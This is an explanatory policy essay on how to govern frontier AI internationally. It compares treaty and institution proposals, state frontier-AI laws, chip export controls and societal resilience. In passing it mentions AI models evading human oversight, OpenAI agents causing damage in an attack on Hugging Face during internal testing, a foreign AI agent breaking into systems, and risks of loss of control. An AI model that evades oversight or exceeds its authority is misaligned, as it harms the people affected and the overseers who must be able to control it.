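Lewis Ho and colleagues described four possible bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). One was a commission that would build scientific agreement about risks, which the UN panel now does in part. Another would set international standards and monitor whether countries followed them, which no existing body does for frontier AI.

One of their other two proposals was a partnership between governments and companies to develop advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it. The other was a joint safety project that would bring leading researchers together and give them the computing power and access to models they need. The institute network shares methods but doesn't run a common laboratory. A joint safety project would suit research in which one success helps everyone, provided that companies let outsiders study their best models.

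Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in 2025. It would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model and how the company guards against theft and makes decisions. The network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable.

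The treaty is conditional because development could continue as long as the audits found the risk acceptable. This might make it easier to accept than a general ban, but governments would still have to agree on how much risk was unacceptable. If American auditors put the chance of losing control of a system at 1% and Chinese auditors put it at 0.01%, the treaty would need a rule for deciding which estimate to use. China would also have to join the network or accept the authority of a body it doesn't belong to.

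*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes the broadest plan, in which countries would first agree on general aims and then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, through a general convention in 1985 and a protocol in 1987 that limited the chemicals damaging it. One advantage is that countries can start to cooperate before they settle every detail.

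Cass-Beggs and colleagues would begin with a protocol on public safety, which would sort AI into four levels of risk.

| Level of risk | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Low | No international regulation |
| Higher | Licences based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Development only in a joint international laboratory |
| Extreme | No development until there are sufficient safety measures |

A council would make political decisions, a scientific commission would advise it, and an agency would set standards and check that countries follow them. A joint laboratory would do research, and a separate body would settle disputes. A small group of countries could start the system, but every country would eventually have to join, because a developer in a non-member country could still endanger everyone.

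The joint laboratory, the most radical part, would end the race between companies to build the most dangerous systems, but it would also put the most powerful AI in one place. A thief who broke in, or a government that gained control of it, could do more damage than if several laboratories each had weaker systems. Countries would also have to decide who could use what the laboratory built.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues treat the sharing of AI's income as a separate problem that also needs international cooperation. They suggest a possible protocol on sharing benefits, and argue that countries and companies should promise to share the gains before they arrive. A company may willingly promise to share enormous profits when it has only a small chance of earning them, but it has much more to lose once it has earned them.

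They also mention that people could lose control gradually as AI systems outcompete them at their jobs, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear. But they focus on weapons and sudden loss of control because these risks are clearer. The safety protocol would therefore do little about gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if no single model were dangerous. A protocol on sharing income could reduce poverty, but it would not by itself keep citizens politically powerful.

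The Strategic Foresight Group's own proposal, a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, would require much less of governments. Each country would keep its own laws but adopt minimum safeguards against AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and against irreversible loss of control. Countries could also keep a shared register of dangerous incidents. The compact would have no central regulator, which might make it acceptable to more governments but would leave nobody to stop a country that ignored it.

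| Proposal | What it would add to present arrangements |
|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' standards body | Monitoring of whether countries follow common rules |
| Ho and colleagues' safety project | Shared computing power and access to models for safety research |
| Conditional safety treaty | International power to pause a dangerous project |
| Framework convention | Licences, a joint laboratory and possibly shared income |
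| Global compact | Common minimum safeguards in national law |

*Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* considers near-term cooperation most feasible on reporting incidents, agreeing on terms for risks and helping countries build expertise, because none of these requires a government to reveal sensitive technical details. The channel between the United States and China fits that pattern. Agreeing on what counts as an incident would be a sensible next step, since the two governments can't warn each other reliably if one counts an agent that reads a few foreign files and the other counts only an agent that causes serious damage.

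## Could national action be enough?

The channel between the United States and China lets the two governments talk but leaves each to regulate its own companies. Many officials and some researchers think this is right. In their view, countries can build expertise and learn from one another, strict laws spread through trade, a powerful state can hold back its rivals, and a well-prepared society can cope with what goes wrong.

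### Building expertise at home

At the Security Council, Kratsios told other governments to make laws for their own people, as the United States would for Americans. MeriTalk reports that he listed what his government had already done without a treaty. It had worked with developers on testing new models and set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

Kratsios said in Delhi in February 2026 that no country can realistically build every part of its AI itself, but that a country can buy the best technology and still make its own decisions, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that he also prefers local rules for particular uses of AI.

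There are good reasons to favor national action. Each country needs people who can test models and secure hospital computers, because a treaty can't do either. Those skills help against nearly every danger, including those no treaty mentions, and a government without them couldn't tell whether other countries were keeping their promises. Governments can also hire outside experts. The European Commission has brought in METR and other specialists to help its regulators notice signs that a model is evading human oversight, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026).

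But regulators have far less money than the industry they regulate. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, notes that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. It also cites an estimate that the companies with the largest data centres would invest $527 billion in 2026, or about $1.4 billion a day. Most regulators can't afford the computing power to test frontier models independently, so they depend on what developers choose to report or let them see.

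Expertise at home also gives a government no authority over laboratories abroad. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a reply to an earlier speech by Kratsios, argues that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic started by a weapon made abroad with AI's help.

American officials are less opposed to joint work than the speeches suggest, and the dispute is partly about who writes the common rules. Jacob Helberg of the State Department said in June 2026 that the government was talking to allies about coordinated responses to some security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). Another official said that the United States would use diplomacy to promote its own cybersecurity standards for AI (Starks, *U.S. wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards*, 2026).

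### Do strict laws spread by themselves?

A large market may be able to regulate foreign companies without asking their governments. According to an article in El Cronista, training a frontier model costs so much that companies will follow the strictest rules everywhere rather than build a separate model for each jurisdiction. The article cites no accounts or contracts as evidence, but it reports that Nick Moës, head of the non-profit The Future Society, told a conference that Californian and European rules were already making multinationals adapt their models worldwide.

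American states have passed several such laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties these laws impose.

| Law | When it applies | What large frontier developers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
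| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In stages since 2025 | Assess and reduce the gravest risks of the most capable models |

Some of the benefits do cross borders. Anyone in Nairobi can read a safety framework that a company publishes for California. An auditor under the Illinois law may examine the same model Kenyans use, and a developer that isolates its tests better to pass the audit also protects Australian websites. New York and Illinois adopted laws much like California's without a treaty, and most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, as Wilkinson and colleagues report.

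However, a company can treat countries differently with a single model by changing who has access to it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Fudan University, 2026). Companies also restrict access by choice. In 2024 Meta chose not to release versions of its Llama models that could interpret images in the EU, blaming unpredictable European regulation. The models' abilities stayed the same, and people elsewhere could still download them.

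How far a rule spreads therefore depends on what it regulates. A rule about training, testing or security applies to work that a company does once for all its customers. With a rule about use, such as the European ban on reading emotions in job interviews, the company can switch off a feature in one region and keep it in another. This supports the argument that national action could be enough, since preventing catastrophe depends mainly on rules about training, testing and security.

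These laws reach only companies that want to do business in the places that passed them. A foreign developer that gives its model away may have no staff or customers in New York. The RAISE Act's main duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that threshold. Even a company with a poor safety plan meets most of California's requirements if it publishes the plan and follows it. Incident reports go to American authorities, so a foreign ministry might not be told that an agent had entered its website.

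Governments have been slower to copy the EU than its supporters hoped. Wilkinson and colleagues find that the "Brussels Effect", the EU's power to set standards that others follow, has not yet appeared in AI. Many countries that might have copied the AI Act have instead chosen lighter rules or closer ties with the United States or China. According to Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), the writer Sebastian Mallaby expects Europe to have to follow the American lead. In the United States, President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI, so Congress or the courts could undo the laws that have spread furthest.

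### Limiting a rival's chips

A government that can't inspect a rival's laboratories may still be able to limit their computing power by banning the sale of advanced AI chips to the rival. These chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and a sales ban, unlike a treaty, doesn't depend on the rival's consent or honesty.

For years the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule is too new for its effect to have been measured. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad entirely,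 according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

China is short of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Yet Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the leaders. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026.

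Developers can get by with fewer chips by training a model on a rival model's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. The company predicts that the United States would lead by 12 to 24 months if it closed such loopholes, and that China would nearly catch up if it didn't. Anthropic competes with these developers, and ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses it of stating its beliefs about China with unfounded confidence and ignoring contrary evidence.

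Suppose the controls work, and Chinese developers reach some dangerous ability 18 months after American ones instead of six. For an extra year, only American companies could cause that kind of accident. That year would leave everyone safer if the companies used it to develop good safeguards and then shared them, but it would achieve little if they used it to build something more powerful.

Slowing the less careful developer would reduce the danger sooner. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese models such as DeepSeek's carried the same risks as American ones without the same safeguards. But US chip controls on China don't restrain American developers, who made 64.5% of the world's notable AI models in 2024, compared with 24.2% for Chinese developers. Tighter controls on China would not have prevented the attack on Hugging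 Face or the break-in in Australia.

Controls can also make rivals more hostile. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, the chance that the leader's AI is safe can be no higher than its lead divided by the enmity between the rivals. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 (invented numbers), the maximum chance of a safe outcome would fall from 60% to 50%. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) warns against using Anthropic's fears to escalate the rivalry with Beijing. He thinks the emphasis on staying ahead of China makes it harder for the two powers to reach an understanding, according to a summary in the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk.

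Even this remedy depends partly on other countries. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, using Dutch machines, and the November rule affects data centres in other countries. The controls would weaken if those governments stopped cooperating.

### Preparing for failure

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world about as gradually as electricity did. Inventing a powerful model is quick, but companies and governments take years to reorganise their work around it, and societies can use that time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can stop capable AI from spreading, and they think trying would leave it in very few hands, where a single failure or abuse could do more damage.

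They therefore want societies to become resilient, with many separate defences close to where harm would occur. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish an advertiser from a fraudster, but an email program can warn the recipient about a suspicious link. Such defences need no treaty, often work whoever built the model, and don't require governments to predict which danger will come first.

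Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. A hospital could resist a cyberattack by asking staff for a second proof of identity when they log in. If attackers got in anyway, it could isolate the infected computers while backup systems kept essential services running, then restore its data from offline copies. It could also report the attack so that other hospitals could prepare. Equivalent measures for job losses include tracking which occupations are at risk, paying unemployment insurance and retraining people.

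Some cybersecurity experts find the worst predictions implausible. *Is AI becoming feral?*, by Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, quotes Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as writing that "fears of AI-induced cyber-Armageddon are overdone". Most of the attacks his former agency described in 2026 relied on familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords, which resilience deals with well.

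But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence about how well most of these measures work against harm from AI. Preparation in one place can also fail because of damage somewhere else. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a country that protected its own power stations could run short of medicines if an attack closed the foreign factories that make them.

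The Hugging Face attack counts against the claim that AI's slow spread gives people time. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a company's internal test, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to adopt them. Slow adoption does more to protect jobs than to protect the world from a laboratory accident. A society also cannot plan to recover from a disaster that leaves nobody unharmed to help.

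### What international control would cost

Bengio and colleagues point out that coordination limits a country's freedom to choose its own rules, reduces experimentation and can require years of bargaining. It can also make it harder for a country to fit its rules to its culture and institutions.

A treaty on how to train frontier models would restrict some countries much more than others. Lesotho has no frontier developers, so it would lose little freedom and could gain some say over foreign companies. The United States would give up much more. Wilkinson and colleagues note that it has no reason to constrain its AI industry through a treaty when it can regulate that industry at home. They also think China can't accept outside inspection of its models' weights and training.

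Experiments with different rules are valuable because nobody yet knows which ones work. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline might bring warnings in time to stop a second attack, or it might produce rushed reports with almost no useful information. California's 15-day deadline will provide a comparison, and the results in Illinois will show whether audits reveal anything that companies don't already publish. A treaty could allow these comparisons to continue if it set only a minimum, such as a report within 15 days, instead of fixing a single method now.

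Bargaining between nearly 200 countries can drag on, and the UN's search for consensus tends to produce whatever the least willing governments will accept. National laws can be slow too. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* doubts that stricter laws would come in time if powerful AI is only a year or two away, as Amodei expects. Delay is therefore more a reason to start with a narrow agreement among a few countries than to rely on national parliaments.

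A more serious worry is that safety rules may protect today's leading companies from smaller competitors. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earned $50 billion a year, but 10% for one that earned $50 million. Al-Shorouk reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the companies that want to coordinate a slowdown of trying to form a cartel.

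Krasodomski thinks governments should be suspicious of any safety policy that obstructs competition, such as a ban on open-source models. He adds that competition might even slow AI down, because companies would have less reason to spend huge sums on training if rivals soon took the profits. That is possible, but in models of racing, more competitors usually make the race more dangerous. Governments could make safety policies less of an obstacle to competition by exempting small companies whose models pose little danger, and by choosing evaluators with no ties to the leading laboratories, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which Krasodomski suggests.

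Finally, a global authority might abuse its power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research until it was safe to continue. People could keep using today's safe AI. But to find secret projects, inspectors would need to know where the world's advanced chips were and what leading researchers were working on. The coalition could use that knowledge to keep other countries weak or spy on their companies.

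Strict limits on the authority's powers would reduce this danger, but inspectors who could visit only registered data centres would miss a hidden one. Governments would have to decide how much intrusion to accept for a better chance of catching a cheat. An authority that only collected incident reports would pose little of this danger, so the objection is strong against sweeping control but not against modest agreements.

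### Where national action runs out

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that countries need to close the gaps that appear when people develop AI in one country and use it in another, though their rules don't need to be identical. Even a government that does everything it can may face an unsafe foreign system, have too few experts to apply its own laws, or find that people have already downloaded a dangerous model.

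In the earlier example with 12 developers, strict rules in only one of two countries left a 9% chance of a serious loss of control each year. Over ten years, the chance was about 62%, compared with 21% if both countries had strict rules. Both could pass such rules without an agreement. But when the danger is moderate, each may gain by going faster than its rival, as in the two-state game. In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson found no meaningful regulation of the race between companies or the race between the two superpowers (Ferguson, 2026). Even if both governments wanted rules, each would need a way to check on the other. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which proposed the conditional safety treaty, points out that such checks will probably require international cooperation, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

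A country without its own experts can follow Kratsios's advice and buy the best American technology. But a country that had built its tax office or cyber defences around Fable 5 would have lost the model in June 2026 because of a decision in Washington. A promise of continued access, or a share in testing facilities owned by several countries, would make such a country less vulnerable, but both require an agreement with others.

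Once an open-weight model has been released, removing it from the websites that host it deters mainly casual users. Developers have better options before release. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times as effective at preventing later misuse as safeguards added after training. Only the government of the developer's own country can easily require the developer to remove this material.

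| Class of risk | Example | Is national action enough? |
|---|---|---|
| National | A biased hiring tool | It suffices if the government has the skills and money to enforce its laws |
| Widespread national | Lost office jobs in many countries | It usually suffices if each government can tax the people who gain |
| Cross-border | A break-in by a foreign AI agent, or profits that companies move abroad | It helps to limit the damage but can't remove the cause |
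| Humanity-wide, from a single source | An extreme pathogen, or a system nobody can stop | It fails unless every country where the danger could start acts well |
| Humanity-wide, built up at home | Gradual disempowerment | It helps for as long as competition leaves governments free to protect their people |

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree to binding rules on the dangers in the last three rows before a crisis forces them to. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international conventions on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. These responses worked best where institutions and experts were already in place. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on which dangers are unacceptable, and give their AI safety institutes the money and authority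 to act in an emergency. They also recommend direct lines between experts in rival countries and tools for shutting down a model quickly.

Most of that preparation is national work, so a government can begin it without waiting for others. But a plan that relies on learning from a crisis works only if people can survive the first crisis and recover from it. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek global protection against loss of control before such a crisis happens. He thinks this effort can succeed only if the United States and China take part.
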